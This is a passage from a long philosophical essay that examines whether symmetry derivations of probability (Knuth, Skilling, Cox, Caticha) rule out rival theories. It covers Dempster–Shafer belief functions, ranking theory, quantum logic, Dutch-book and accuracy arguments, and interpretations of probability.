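If two real numbers are not equal, one is larger, so anyone who gives every statement a real number can compare any two statements. Halpern calls this a strong assumption because it rules out incomparable beliefs.

Supporters of imprecise probability represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a complete and precise opinion. Suppose the members' probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.6 for rain tomorrow and from 0.3 to 0.5 for a train strike. Some members may think rain more likely and others the strike, and the two ranges have no natural ranking. This differs from a tie,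 where raising every member's probability for rain by 0.01 would put rain ahead. Here, the same increase would change rain's range to [0.21, 0.61], which still has no natural ranking against [0.3, 0.5].

The standard example is an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. With a set of probability functions, red has probability 1/3 and blue has the range [0, 2/3], so in both cases people are choosing the bet with known odds. Another explanation keeps single probabilities. In real life, people who offer bets often have an advantage,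 and the choices may come from a habit of suspecting one.

Caticha defends the single number by saying that the theory measures only the intensity of belief, and that an intensity, by definition, can only be greater or smaller. Caticha adds that rankings of belief must be transitive, meaning that if a is more believable than b, and b than c, then a is more believable than c. But a transitive ranking can leave some pairs of statements unranked. If we rank one statement above another only when every committee member does, the ranking is transitive but does not rank rain against the strike.

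Van Horn gives a more practical defence, that a single number is the simplest option and lets people choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Jaynes also argued for comparability on practical grounds. But *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* points out that he admitted that plausibilities which cannot all be ranked might be a reasonable alternative.

Every probability function in the committee obeys the sum and product rules, so supporters of imprecise probability can accept everything that Knuth and Skilling derive about a single function. They object to using only one function when there is little evidence. The philosopher Mark Kaplan says that someone who does so is "not giving evidence its due".

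### Calculating the whole from its parts

Dempster–Shafer theory allows evidence to support "Alice or the Knave" without supporting either of them individually. As *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 2013) explains, the evidence gives statements weights that total 1. The *belief* in a statement is the total weight of the statements that imply it, and its *plausibility* is the total weight of the statements compatible with it.

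Suppose a guard reports that someone stole the tarts, but the guard did not see who. If the guard is 70% reliable, "someone stole the tarts" gets a weight of 0.7. The remaining 0.3 goes to the statement that is always true, because an unreliable report is not evidence for or against the theft.

| Evidence | Belief in Alice | Belief in the Knave | Belief in "Alice or the Knave" |
|---|---|---|---|
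| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A report from a guard who is 70% reliable | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A report from a guard who is always right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No rule ⊕ works for these beliefs, because it would have to give 0, 0.7 and 1 for the same inputs, 0 and 0. If all the weight goes to atoms, belief equals plausibility and the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

Dubois and Prade want to separate ignorance from randomness. Someone who has tossed a coin a million times and seen equal numbers of heads and tails gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the first person has a belief of 0.5 in each side, while the second has a belief of 0 in each.

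A defender of probability can reply that the two people differ in how they would learn. Van Horn notes that Bayesians, who use probabilities for degrees of belief, handle such cases by giving probabilities to the possible values of the coin's chance of heads. If all values start out equally probable, one head raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. After the million tosses, one more head raises it only to 0.5000005. A single probability function can represent this difference, but it needs a starting distribution over the coin's possible chances, and someone who knows nothing about the coin has no obvious basis for choosing one.

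Shafer considers whether there is life around the star Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about this and divides probability equally between "life" and "no life" gives life 1/2. Dividing it equally among "life", "planets without life" and "no planets" gives life 1/3. Van Horn replies that the longer list contains the information that life requires planets, so the numbers should differ. Dubois and Prade give an example with a worse result. Someone who knows nothing about a horse race might give 1/2 to "horse 4 wins" and 1/2 to "an even-numbered horse wins", which means that "an even-numbered horse other than 4 wins" has probability zero.

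Dubois and Prade anticipate the objection that one should find out how many horses are running before assigning probabilities, which they consider good advice for games of chance. But people who build expert systems often do not know all the possibilities, and cannot rebuild the system whenever they discover another possibility. This is a good reason to want another tool for such work, but it does not show that the probabilities would be wrong once all the possibilities were known.

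Caticha assumes a rule for "or" on the grounds that rational beliefs in "a or b" must be "somehow related" to the separate beliefs in a and b, and openly calls this a preconceived notion. Dempster–Shafer theory also relates them. Its belief functions are superadditive, which means that the belief in a whole is at least the sum of the beliefs in its separate parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. The derivations need the much stronger condition that the beliefs in the parts exactly determine the belief in the whole.

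Using two numbers for each statement does not restore the rule. In Ellsberg's urn, blue and yellow each have the range [0, 2/3], and "blue or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3. Suppose another urn has 90 marbles, of which at most 60 are blue, at most 60 are yellow, and any number may be green. Blue and yellow have the same ranges in this urn, but "blue or yellow" can have any probability from 0 to 1. Skilling and Knuth allow an object to have several numbers, but under their theorem each number adds separately. The lower limits of blue and yellow would then add to 0, but the lower limit of "blue or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn is 2/3.

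### Maxima and minima

Possibility theory, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced, gives "a or b" the larger of the values of a and b. Combining 0.5 with either 0.3 or 0.4 therefore gives 0.5, which breaks strict order.

Dubois and Prade show that this rule follows from Dempster–Shafer theory when the statements that carry weight are nested, each implying the next. Suppose the evidence gives 0.5 to "the Knave did it", 0.2 to "the Knave or Alice did it" and 0.3 to the statement that is always true. The plausibility of the Knave is 1, because all the evidence is compatible with the Knave's guilt. The plausibility of Alice is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and that of "no one" is 0.3. "Alice or no one" also has plausibility 0.5, because any evidence compatible with "no one" is also compatible with Alice. Moving 0.1 from "the Knave or Alice" to the statement that is always true raises "no one"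 to 0.4 but leaves Alice and "Alice or no one" at 0.5.

Knuth and Skilling require strict order because they think a fragile ranking would be of little use. For random events they are clearly right. Someone who holds 999 of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery has a much better chance of winning than someone who holds one, and a rule that takes the maximum would treat them alike. The case for strict order is weaker when several possibilities are open for the same reason. If the only doubt about the Knave's guilt is whether a witness was mistaken, adding more names to the list of other suspects does not make a mistake more likely.

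In ranking theory, developed by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, each statement has a rank that measures how firmly someone disbelieves it, with 0 meaning no disbelief. The rank of "a or b" is the smaller of the ranks of a and b. Suppose the Knave has rank 0, Alice 1 and "no one" 2. The rank of "Alice or no one" is then 1, and it would still be 1 if "no one" had rank 3. Someone who learns that the Knave is innocent subtracts 1 from the other ranks, which leaves Alice at 0 and "no one" at 1.

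Ranks therefore add along a chain. The Knave's innocence has rank 1, and "no one" has rank 1 given his innocence, so "no one" has rank 2. Grouping makes no difference to adding ranks or to taking their minimum. The distributive condition also holds. For example, the smaller of 1 and 2, plus 3, is 4, and so is the smaller of 1 + 3 and 2 + 3. If the ranks of independent systems also add, ranking theory satisfies all four of Knuth and Skilling's symmetries about regrouping and distributing and fails only the two about order.

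Spohn's theory is meant to describe plain belief as well as degrees of belief. Someone who disbelieves both "Alice did it" and "no one did it" should also disbelieve "Alice or no one did it", and the minimum rule ensures this. Probability does not ensure it. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one certain winner, each ticket's probability of winning is 0.001, which may seem low enough to disbelieve that it will win, but it is certain that one of them will. Strict order rules out Spohn's account of plain belief because it makes small chances always accumulate.

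Strict order also matters in Van Horn's later theorem, which does not assume that plausibilities are numbers. Someone who professes complete ignorance might give the range [0, 1] to both "there is life around Sirius" and "there are planets around Sirius". But if life requires planets and planets do not require life, the theorem requires "life" to be strictly less plausible, so the two cannot have the same range. The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude complete ignorance of this kind before it shows that any two plausibilities are comparable.

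### One rule for every subject

Caticha requires rules of reasoning to apply to every subject, because otherwise "they fail when most needed", which is when people know little about a problem. This requirement also answers Halpern's twelve-point example.

Dubois and Prade use different rules for different kinds of evidence. They do not reject the laws of probability "when they apply", but they use possibility theory when the evidence is imprecise in the way the nested statements are. Two versions of the tarts problem show the difference:

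- The evidence gives 0.3 to Alice, 0.3 to "no one" and 0.4 to the Knave. "Alice or no one" has a plausibility of 0.6, the sum of its parts.
- The evidence gives 0.7 to the Knave and 0.3 to the statement that is always true. Alice and "no one" again have a plausibility of 0.3 each, but "Alice or no one" also has 0.3, the maximum of its parts.

Each version has its own associative rule for joining, but no single ⊕ can turn 0.3 and 0.3 into both 0.6 and 0.3. Dubois and Prade can still agree with Caticha that reasoning needs a general method. Theirs is the system of weights, which covers both versions, and the rule for joining depends on how the weights are distributed.

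The demand for one rule also excludes coarse scales of belief. Suppose someone uses only five grades, from "impossible" to "certain". With ten equally credible suspects, strict order requires "one of the first two" to rank above "the first", "one of the first three" to rank above that, and so on, which takes ten grades besides "impossible". A rule based on the maximum works with five grades for any number of suspects.

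Van Horn replied to Halpern that even one statement can have infinitely many plausibilities. For example, the plausibility that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour depends on its measured half-life. This reply also counts against coarse scales. It is convincing for atoms, but it gives no reason to make equally fine distinctions about who committed a theft.

### Statements about quantum systems

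Knuth and Skilling represent every statement as a set of possibilities, so "and" always distributes over "or". *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (Grillo, 2026) describes the usual representation of statements about a quantum system, in which this distributive law fails. Each statement corresponds to a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. "And" gives what two subspaces have in common, and "or" gives the smallest subspace that contains both.

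The simplest case is a flat plane with three lines through the origin: a horizontal line h, a vertical line v and a diagonal d. Any two lines meet only at the origin, which represents the absurdity, and together span the whole plane, which represents the statement that is always true. So "d, and either h or v" is d, because "h or v" is the whole plane. But "d and h, or d and v" is the absurdity, because "d and h" and "d and v" are each the absurdity. Regrouping still works, since joining all three lines gives the whole plane however they are grouped.

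Suppose the system is certain to pass a test for d. By the Born rule, it passes a test for h or a test for v with probability 1/2 each. These add up to 1, the probability of "h or v". But "h or d" is also the whole plane, so it too has probability 1, while the probabilities of h and d add up to 3/2, even though the two lines share only the absurdity. Strict order also fails, because h has a lower value than d, yet joining v to either gives the same statement. The sum rule holds only for perpendicular lines such as h and v, which a single measurement can tell apart.

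Supporters of quantum logic drop the distributive law because they think physics determines which statements about a system make sense and how they combine. Skilling and Knuth say quantum theory involves "no mystery or weirdness, just ordinary probabilistic inference". They can give the same answer here as they do for the two slits. A test for h and a test for d are different experiments, so "h or d" does not describe the possible results of either one. The recorded results of any actual experiment form an ordinary list, and the distributive law holds for them. This answer is enough for someone who wants to predict results, but not for someone who wants a logic of the system's own properties.

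Grillo constructs the statements about an experiment repeated many times, and proves that they obey the distributive law only if the statements about a single run do. Repeating the experiment therefore does not turn quantum logic into classical logic. Grillo is now working on a version of Cox's axioms for such statements.

### Infinitely many parts

Kolmogorov's theory also has an axiom called countable additivity. If infinitely many events can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no two of them can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Mathematicians use this axiom to prove, for example, the strong law of large numbers, which implies that the proportion of heads in endless tosses of a fair coin approaches 1/2 with probability 1.

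A proof that joins parts one at a time cannot establish countable additivity, the sum rule for an infinite sequence of exclusive statements. Suppose someone picks a positive whole number, and 1 has probability 1/4, 2 has 1/8, 3 has 1/16, and so on. Any finite set of numbers gets the sum of its members' probabilities, and the statement that the number lies outside that set gets the remainder. The sum rule then holds for any finite number of exclusive statements, every possible statement has a positive probability, and adding numbers to a set always raises its probability. But the probabilities of the individual numbers add up to only 1/2, although the number is certain to be one of them. Countable additivity requires them to add up to 1, so it excludes this assignment, which the finite rules allow.

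Knuth and Skilling think it "methodologically proper to axiomatize finite systems before any optional passage towards infinity". They argue that people and their instruments are finite, so a finite, perhaps very long, list of states is enough for any practical model. Staying finite also avoids distinctions that no observation could detect. Jaynes similarly accepted results about infinite cases only when they were well-defined limits of finite ones.

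Under this policy, some questions about infinite collections have answers and others do not. If someone picks a number from 1 to N at random, the probability that it is even approaches 1/2 as N grows. The probability that its first digit is 1 has no limit. It is 111/999, or about 0.11, when N is 999, and 1,111/1,999, or about 0.56, when N is 1,999. Leaving the second question unanswered seems sensible, since the answer depends on which values of N one uses to approach infinity. But someone who uses the whole of Kolmogorov's theory also needs a reason to accept countable additivity, which the finite derivation does not supply.

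### Whether departures contradict the symmetries

Anomalous pairs already count against Knuth and Skilling's claim that every departure from the standard formulas, apart from a change of scale, contradicts the symmetries. The rival theories are a separate problem for this claim, because most of them accept everything the derivations assume about regrouping. All the theories in the table at the start of this section treat "(Alice or the Knave) or no one" and "Alice or (the Knave or no one)" as the same statement, so the fact that grouping makes no difference gives people who use belief functions or ranks no reason to give them up.

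Possibility theory and ranking theory contradict the symmetries, if strict order counts as one, but Dempster–Shafer theory need not. Suppose the evidence gives 0.2 each to Alice, the Knave and "no one", 0.3 to "Alice or the Knave", and 0.1 to the statement that is always true. The beliefs are 0.2 for each atom, 0.7 for "Alice or the Knave", 0.4 for each of the other two pairs, and 1 for the whole. Every statement has a higher value than the statements that imply it, as Knuth and Skilling require. The symmetries of joining, pairing and chaining also hold, since they are facts about statements and do not depend on the numbers. But joining two atoms, each with belief 0.2, gives 0.7 in one case and 0.4 in the other two, so no change of scale can turn these beliefs into probabilities.

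The conflict appears only when Knuth and Skilling turn the symmetries into axioms about numbers. Their symmetry about order compares a statement with another that it implies, but the corresponding axiom compares any two values, including those of Alice and "no one", neither of which implies the other. The axiom also assumes that ⊕ exists. Someone who believes that evidence can support a pair of suspects without supporting either one has no reason to accept the step from symmetries to axioms.

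Knuth and Skilling could reply that they wanted a calculus that gives the value of a whole from the values of its parts, and that a theory without ⊕ is not a competitor. Read that way, and with anomalous pairs excluded, their claim holds for anyone who accepts all five assumptions, but it is no argument against rejecting one of them. Van Horn's defence of the single number is more modest and easier to accept. He calls it a desirable property "as long as it does not lead to an unsatisfactory theory".

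## Whether the derivation tells anyone what to believe

Someone could accept all five assumptions and still ask why their own confidence should follow the sum rule. Knuth and Skilling prove that if the numbers attached to statements obey the symmetries, then on some scale those numbers follow the rules of probability. Concluding that a person's degrees of belief ought to follow those rules requires a further premise about what people ought to do.

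The difference is easy to miss because the theorem also covers quantities such as weight. If two bags of flour weigh 2 kg and 3 kg, and a scale shows 4 kg for both together, the reading is wrong. But if a detective has confidence 0.30 that Alice stole the tarts, 0.40 that the Knave did, and 0.55 that one or the other did, these numbers may accurately describe the detective's confidence, in which case any error is in the confidence itself.

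### One question with two answers

Caticha supplies the missing premise. He is concerned with "beliefs as they ought to be", held by an idealised person without human limitations, and he requires that two ways of calculating the same degree of belief give the same result. He defends this requirement by asking, "How else could we claim to be rational?"

Suppose the detective got 0.55 by adding half the smaller value to the larger, a rule that is not associative. If the Cook becomes a suspect too, with a value of 0.20, the detective's confidence that one of the three did it is 0.65 or 0.60, depending on which two suspects' values the detective combines first.

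That is a real fault in the rule, but a detective who has no rule, and simply feels 0.30, 0.40 and 0.55 sure of the three statements, gives each of them one value. These numbers are consistent with the symmetries. Raised to the power 1.553, they become 0.154, 0.241 and 0.395, and the first two sum to the third, so under the theorem they would count as ordinary probabilities on another scale. To criticise this detective, one needs either more of the detective's opinions or a reason to care about the scale.

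Even when someone clearly gives two answers, we can ask why that is bad. In *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, Williams asks whether, for logic in general, we must take the value of consistency as a brute fact or can explain it by some other goal. Two older arguments for the rules of probability start from such goals, one from avoiding losses and the other from getting close to the truth.

### A sure loss

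The British philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and de Finetti in the 1930s, connected degrees of belief with betting prices. On this view, someone with confidence 0.30 in Alice's guilt should regard $0.30 as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if Alice did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how to exploit anyone whose prices break the sum rule. In the detective's case, a bookmaker sells the detective a ticket on Alice for $0.30 and one on the Knave for $0.40, and buys a ticket on "Alice or the Knave" from the detective for $0.55.

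| Culprit | Ticket on Alice | Ticket on the Knave | Ticket sold on "Alice or the Knave" | Detective's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | +$0.70 | −$0.40 | −$0.45 | −$0.15 |
| The Knave | −$0.30 | +$0.60 | −$0.45 | −$0.15 |
| No one | −$0.30 | −$0.40 | +$0.55 | −$0.15 |

The detective considers each of the three trades fair, but loses 15 cents whoever is guilty. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the rules of probability.

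The detective can refuse to bet. A careless bookmaker might also take the other side of all three trades and hand the detective a sure gain of 15 cents, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech Book". So the fault cannot be that the detective will lose money. Ramsey explained it better when he wrote that the choices of someone who broke the rules would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Together, the tickets on Alice and the Knave always pay the same as the joint ticket, yet the detective values the pair at $0.70 and the joint ticket at $0.55. This is very close to Caticha's complaint about two answers to one question, except that here the answers are about what something is worth to the detective.

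The betting argument assumes that the two tickets together are worth the sum of their prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus, and who might accept either of two $2 bets but reasonably refuse to take both. Measuring the stakes in units of value instead of dollars helps only if those units add. Knuth and Skilling fairly complain that de Finetti assumed addition, which they derive. But because dollars already have a scale, the assumption also lets the betting argument reject 0.30, 0.40 and 0.55, which the symmetries allow.

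### A forecast that is worse in every case

In 1998 the philosopher Jim Joyce proposed an argument that doesn't involve bets. It treats degrees of belief as estimates of the truth, with 1 ideal for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, squares each statement's distance from the ideal and adds the squares. If Alice is guilty, the detective's three errors are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.45, which give a score of 0.8525. Another forecast, with 0.25 for Alice, 0.35 for the Knave and 0.60 for "Alice or the Knave", obeys the sum rule and has a lower score than the detective's whatever happened.

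| Culprit | Penalty for 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 | Penalty for 0.25, 0.35, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8525 | 0.8450 |
| The Knave | 0.6525 | 0.6450 |
| No one | 0.5525 | 0.5450 |

The second forecast dominates the first, so the detective can know, without any evidence about the theft, that it is more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states the general theorem. For a wide class of scores, each set of credences that breaks the rules is dominated by some probability function, and nothing dominates a probability function. These scores are continuous and "strictly proper", meaning that anyone whose credences are probabilities expects those credences to score better than any others.

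The argument depends on the choice of score. Suppose one adds the distances instead of their squares. Giving Alice, the Knave and "no one" 1/3 each then incurs a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whoever is guilty. Giving all three 0 incurs a penalty of only 1, so disbelieving every possibility would dominate a reasonable probability function. Joyce rules out this score because it is not strictly proper. He defends this condition by arguing that any probability function can be the only rational response to some body of evidence, so a score should not give people a reason to abandon it. This is plausible, but it gives probability functions a special status before the argument has justified it.

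Accuracy can also conflict with evidence. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, but has confidence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Lowering the confidence in tails to 0.3 would make the two numbers add up to 1, but the new forecast would score worse than the original if the coin landed tails. The theorem shows that something is wrong with the original pair of credences, but Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson pointed out that every forecast that dominates it changes the 0.7, the one number that matches the evidence.

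### Whether a weak argument harms a strong one

Knuth and Skilling want to discard the betting argument. They call it "a tactical error" to support a strong argument such as symmetry with a weak one such as betting, because a sceptic can refute the weak argument and seem to have refuted the strong one. They also think the betting argument gets the order wrong, because anyone who wants to reason about bets in numbers must already be using the calculus.

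This isn't good advice, because the two arguments have different conclusions. The symmetry argument shows that numbers which break the rules of probability on every scale misrepresent how statements combine under a single rule, but it doesn't show that this is harmful. The betting argument does identify a harm, which is that incoherent beliefs, in the words of the philosopher Pettigrew, "will always guide action in some way that is bad or undesirable". The accuracy argument identifies another, which is that such beliefs are further from the truth than they need to be. Anyone who asks why they should want a consistent general method of reasoning needs something like the betting and accuracy arguments, despite their gaps, though people who already want such a method can do without them.

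*The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* examines the logic that Cox's version of the derivation assumes, and similarly concludes that the theorem does not show probability to be the only coherent way to represent uncertainty.

The betting approach is still in use. Weiss's doctoral dissertation, *Redesigning Quantum Theory* (2026), treats quantum theory as a guide for someone betting on the consequences of their own actions. It defines an event's probability as the price at which a gambler would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs. Weiss derives the sum rule from the requirement that the gambler avoid a sure loss, and the product rule from tickets with refunds.

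With the original probabilities in the tarts problem (2/9 for Alice, 4/9 for the Knave and 3/9 for no one), consider a $0.40 ticket that pays $1 if Alice is guilty and refunds its price if the Knave is. The refund cancels the bet if the Knave did it, so $0.40 is the price of "someone did it" given that the Knave did not. Holding this ticket is the same as holding two others: one that pays $1 if Alice did it, worth 2/9 of a dollar, and one that pays $0.40 if the Knave did, worth 4/9 of $0.40. Together these also come to $0.40. In general,

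P(x given y) = P(x and y) + P(x given y) P(not y)

and since P(not y) is 1 − P(y), this rearranges to the product rule. Weiss calls the laws of probability "essentially good advice" for anyone who has a stake in success. That is a norm with a condition attached, and the condition is easy to accept.

### Opposite opinions that both comply

All three arguments restrict how a person's degrees of belief fit together, but none of them determines the starting values. Knuth and Skilling leave those to insight into the problem.

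Suppose a bent coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time. Anna has confidence 0.9 that it favours heads, and Ben has confidence 0.1. They toss it once, it lands heads, and both update their confidence using Bayes' theorem.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The coin favours heads, before the toss | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| The first toss will be heads | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| The coin favours heads, after the toss | 0.964 | 0.250 |
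| The second toss will be heads | 0.732 | 0.375 |

The toss triples the odds for each of them, from 9 to 1 up to 27 to 1 for Anna, and from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 3 for Ben. They have learned the same thing and made no mistakes, but Anna would still bet on heads and Ben on tails. Ben would need four heads in a row to reach the confidence Anna started with.

More evidence does not always settle such a disagreement. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) compares two starting points for the question of whether the sun will always rise. Laplace spread probability evenly over every possible long-run frequency of sunrises. After 98 sunrises, this gives a probability of 99/100 that the sun will rise tomorrow, but exactly 0 that it will rise forever. The physicist Harold Jeffreys put half the initial probability on "forever" and spread the rest evenly. The same 98 sunrises then give "forever" a probability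 of 99/100. Forbidding zeros, as Knuth and Skilling's strict order does, would not make the two answers agree. Someone who initially gave "forever" a probability of one in a million would give it only about one in ten thousand after the same 98 sunrises.

Costa argues that the problem of induction, which asks what justifies inferring the future from the past, dissolves once we ask only for coherent beliefs. Sunrises give a reason to doubt this. However many sunrises a person has seen, coherence permits them to expect either that the sun will rise tomorrow or that it won't, so someone who wants to know which to believe needs some other basis for choosing.

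Starting probabilities could come from Laplace's rule of treating cases equally when nothing distinguishes them, which would give Anna and Ben 1/2 each. Maximising entropy gives the same probabilities when nothing else is known, but both methods need a list of cases first. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 3 cm, and we know nothing else about their sizes. If equal ranges of side length are equally probable, the chance that a cube's side is at most 2 cm is 1/2. If equal ranges of volume are equally probable, the chance is 7/26, or about 0.27, because the volumes run from 1 to 27 cubic centimetres and a 2 cm cube has a volume of 8. Van Horn's reply to such puzzles is that the longer list contains an extra fact, but that does not help here, because describing the same cubes by volume adds no information. Using only finite lists does not help either, because measuring the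 cubes with a ruler and with a measuring jug, each marked in equal steps, gives different finite lists of cases.

Evidence can give better guidance when it is available. If Anna and Ben learned that the coin's chance of heads was 0.76, both should presumably expect heads with confidence 0.76. The sum and product rules do not imply this norm, which the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle. The accuracy argument implies it only with the extra premise that people should defer to chances. Where there is neither a privileged description nor enough evidence, people have to rely on judgement, and the rules of probability allow any judgement that is coherent.

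### Changing one's mind

The calculus also does not cover the step from conditional probability to learning. Before the toss, Anna's probability that the coin favours heads, given that it lands heads, is 0.675/0.70, or 0.964. Adopting that number as her new probability once she has seen heads is a further step, called conditioning or, among philosophers, conditionalization.

Suppose the coin lands heads and Anna says she is now only 0.5 confident that it favours heads. Her new numbers may satisfy the sum and product rules, just as her old ones did. Knuth and Skilling build conditioning into their notation, but their symmetries apply to a single function p and don't require Anna to keep the same function after the toss.

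A bookmaker can exploit Anna if she plans this change. Before the toss, the bookmaker sells her a ticket for $0.964 that pays $1 if the coin favours heads and refunds its price if the toss lands tails. If the toss lands heads, the bookmaker buys the ticket back at her new price, $0.50, and she loses $0.464. To make her lose after tails as well, the bookmaker also sells her a second ticket before the toss, which pays $0.464 if the toss lands heads. It costs $0.325, which she considers fair because she thinks heads has probability 0.7. She now loses $0.325 either way. Lewis devised this strategy, and it depends on the bookmaker knowing her plan. If Anna changes her mind without having planned to, the bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit this way. Weiss agrees that without further assumptions, no coherence argument shows that a gambler must conditionalize.

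The original accuracy arguments have the same limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they support planning to conditionalize when a person knows which pieces of evidence might arrive. They do not directly show that the person must carry out the plan.

Weiss instead uses the reflection principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, under which a person's present confidence should equal the average of the confidence levels they might have later, weighted by how probable they think each one is. If Anna plans to conditionalize, she expects to be at 0.964 with probability 0.7 and at 0.75 with probability 0.3, which averages to the 0.9 she has now. But the principle has exceptions. In an example by David Christensen, someone has just taken a drug that will make them believe in an hour that they can fly. This should not raise their present confidence that they can fly, because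 they have good reason to distrust that later belief.

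## Whether the derivation settles what probability is

Someone can accept the rules as good advice for their own beliefs and still think many probabilities have nothing to do with belief. A physicist who gives a radium atom a probability of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year seems to be describing radium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to introduce the problem of what makes such a statement true or false. *Probability and Induction* (Psillos and Stergiou, 2024) mentions four things the statement might be about: observed frequencies, real tendencies, personal belief and logic.

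- On the frequency account, which the mathematician Richard von Mises developed, the number describes a long run of cases. About 4 in every 10,000 radium atoms decay each year.
- On the propensity account of the philosopher Karl Popper, each atom has a physical tendency of that strength to decay, even if it is the only radium atom in the world.
- On the personal account of Ramsey and de Finetti, the number is the speaker's own degree of confidence.
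- On the logical account, which the economist John Maynard Keynes defended in 1921, the number measures how strongly one statement supports another. What physicists know about radium supports "this atom will decay within a year" to degree 0.0004, whatever anyone happens to believe.

### What the authors conclude

Those who derive the rules from symmetries disagree about which of these accounts the result supports. Cox and Jaynes interpret probability as an extension of logic. Ordinary logic can show that premises prove or refute a conclusion, and probability covers the cases in between. Van Horn explains in *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* that Jaynes relied on Cox's theorem to argue that no other extension is viable.

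Caticha speaks of degrees of rational belief and thinks that Cox's approach "solves the long standing problem of interpretation". He argues that degrees of belief have to follow the rules of probability, so calling them probabilities will never be a mistake. But he also says that one can pursue the algebra "irrespective of any interpretation", and he had already used it for quantum amplitudes, which are not beliefs.

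Knuth (2016), in *A Modern History of Probability Theory*, a talk to a group of Bayesians, compared three ideas of probability, as a degree of truth, a degree of rational belief, and a degree of implication. Knuth preferred the last, and quoted a remark by Skilling against degrees of truth: "You wouldn't know the truth if I told it to you!" The physicist Anthony Garrett had held a view similar to Knuth's, which he called "implicability" and attributed to Keynes. Knuth disagreed with that attribution, as Keynes wrote of "the degree of belief which it is rational to entertain".

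Knuth's main argument came from the astronomer Jeffrey Scargle and concerns models that scientists know to be approximations. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is not exactly true. If probability measured how strongly we believe the law, its probability would be zero, and no data could raise it. Yet scientists compare approximate models all the time, and Knuth concluded that nobody can do so honestly while thinking of probability as a degree of truth or of rational belief.

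Changing the name to "degree of implication" doesn't solve this problem. What we know implies that Newton's law is not exactly true, so in that context the law's degree of implication is still zero. To get a positive number, we must choose a context that leaves this knowledge out, such as "one of these three models is exactly right". That context might imply Newton's law to degree 0.6, even though nobody believes the context. But someone who prefers to talk about belief can similarly say that they would be 0.6 confident in Newton's law if they supposed that one of the three models was exactly right.

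Garrett said that anyone who derives the laws of probability must "engage with what 'probability' means", but he also promised a "get-out" for readers who rejected his definition. Knuth offered his audience one too. By 2018, Skilling and Knuth no longer defended any of the three ideas. They wrote that "symmetries are silent on interpretation" and that probabilities are proportions, just as the sectors of a pie chart are proportions of a disc.

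*Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* proposes another reading, close to the logical one. It treats "evidence" and "belief" as synonyms but prefers "evidence", because "belief" suggests something weakly justified and possibly irrational. P(A | B) measures the evidence that B provides for A, and is the same number whether or not anyone knows that B is true. Two people who apply the axioms properly will therefore agree on P(A | B) even if they disagree about whether B is true.

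### Puddings, burglaries and beliefs

The derivation cannot establish which of these readings is correct. Suppose we have four sets of things with the values 2, 4 and 3.

| What has the values 2, 4 and 3 | What the first item's share, 2/9, describes |
|---|---|
| Three pieces of a pudding, in hundreds of grams | How much of the pudding is in the first piece |
| Nine past burglaries, by servants, guests and strangers | How often the burglar was a servant |
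| Three sectors of a disc, in units of 40° | How much of the disc the first sector covers |
| A detective's confidence in three suspects, in ninths | How sure the detective is of the first suspect |

In every row, joining and chaining work as they do for the three suspects in the tarts problem. All four sets satisfy the premises, so the theorem applies to all of them. Because the proof uses only what the sets have in common, it cannot show which of them probability is.

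Satisfying the rules is also not enough to make something a probability. As *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* points out, lengths obey the rules once we scale them so that the whole has length 1, but we don't learn from them what probability is. If a stick is 9 cm long and someone paints the first 2 cm red, the red part is 2/9 of the stick, but that fraction doesn't involve any uncertainty.

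One could define probability as whatever obeys the rules, much as a point in modern geometry is whatever satisfies David Hilbert's axioms. Skilling and Knuth come close to this view. This definition settles the question, but under it the painted part of the stick has a probability of 2/9, and we need a new word for the kind of probability that matters when we decide whether to take an umbrella.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon set three tests for an interpretation of probability: it must satisfy the rules of probability, there must be some way to find out the values, and the values must be useful as a guide to what to expect. The symmetry derivation bears only on the first test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, we shouldn't take even that test too seriously, because Salmon's own list of rules was inconsistent. It implied that,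 given an empty class, any X and its opposite each have probability 1, which adds up to 2. No interpretation could have passed, but Salmon's discussion of the merits of each one was still worth reading.

Caticha's argument about naming fails for the same reason. If degrees of belief follow the rules, calling them probabilities causes no errors in calculation, but neither does calling the sectors of a disc probabilities. The argument shows that rational belief is an acceptable interpretation, not that it is the only one.

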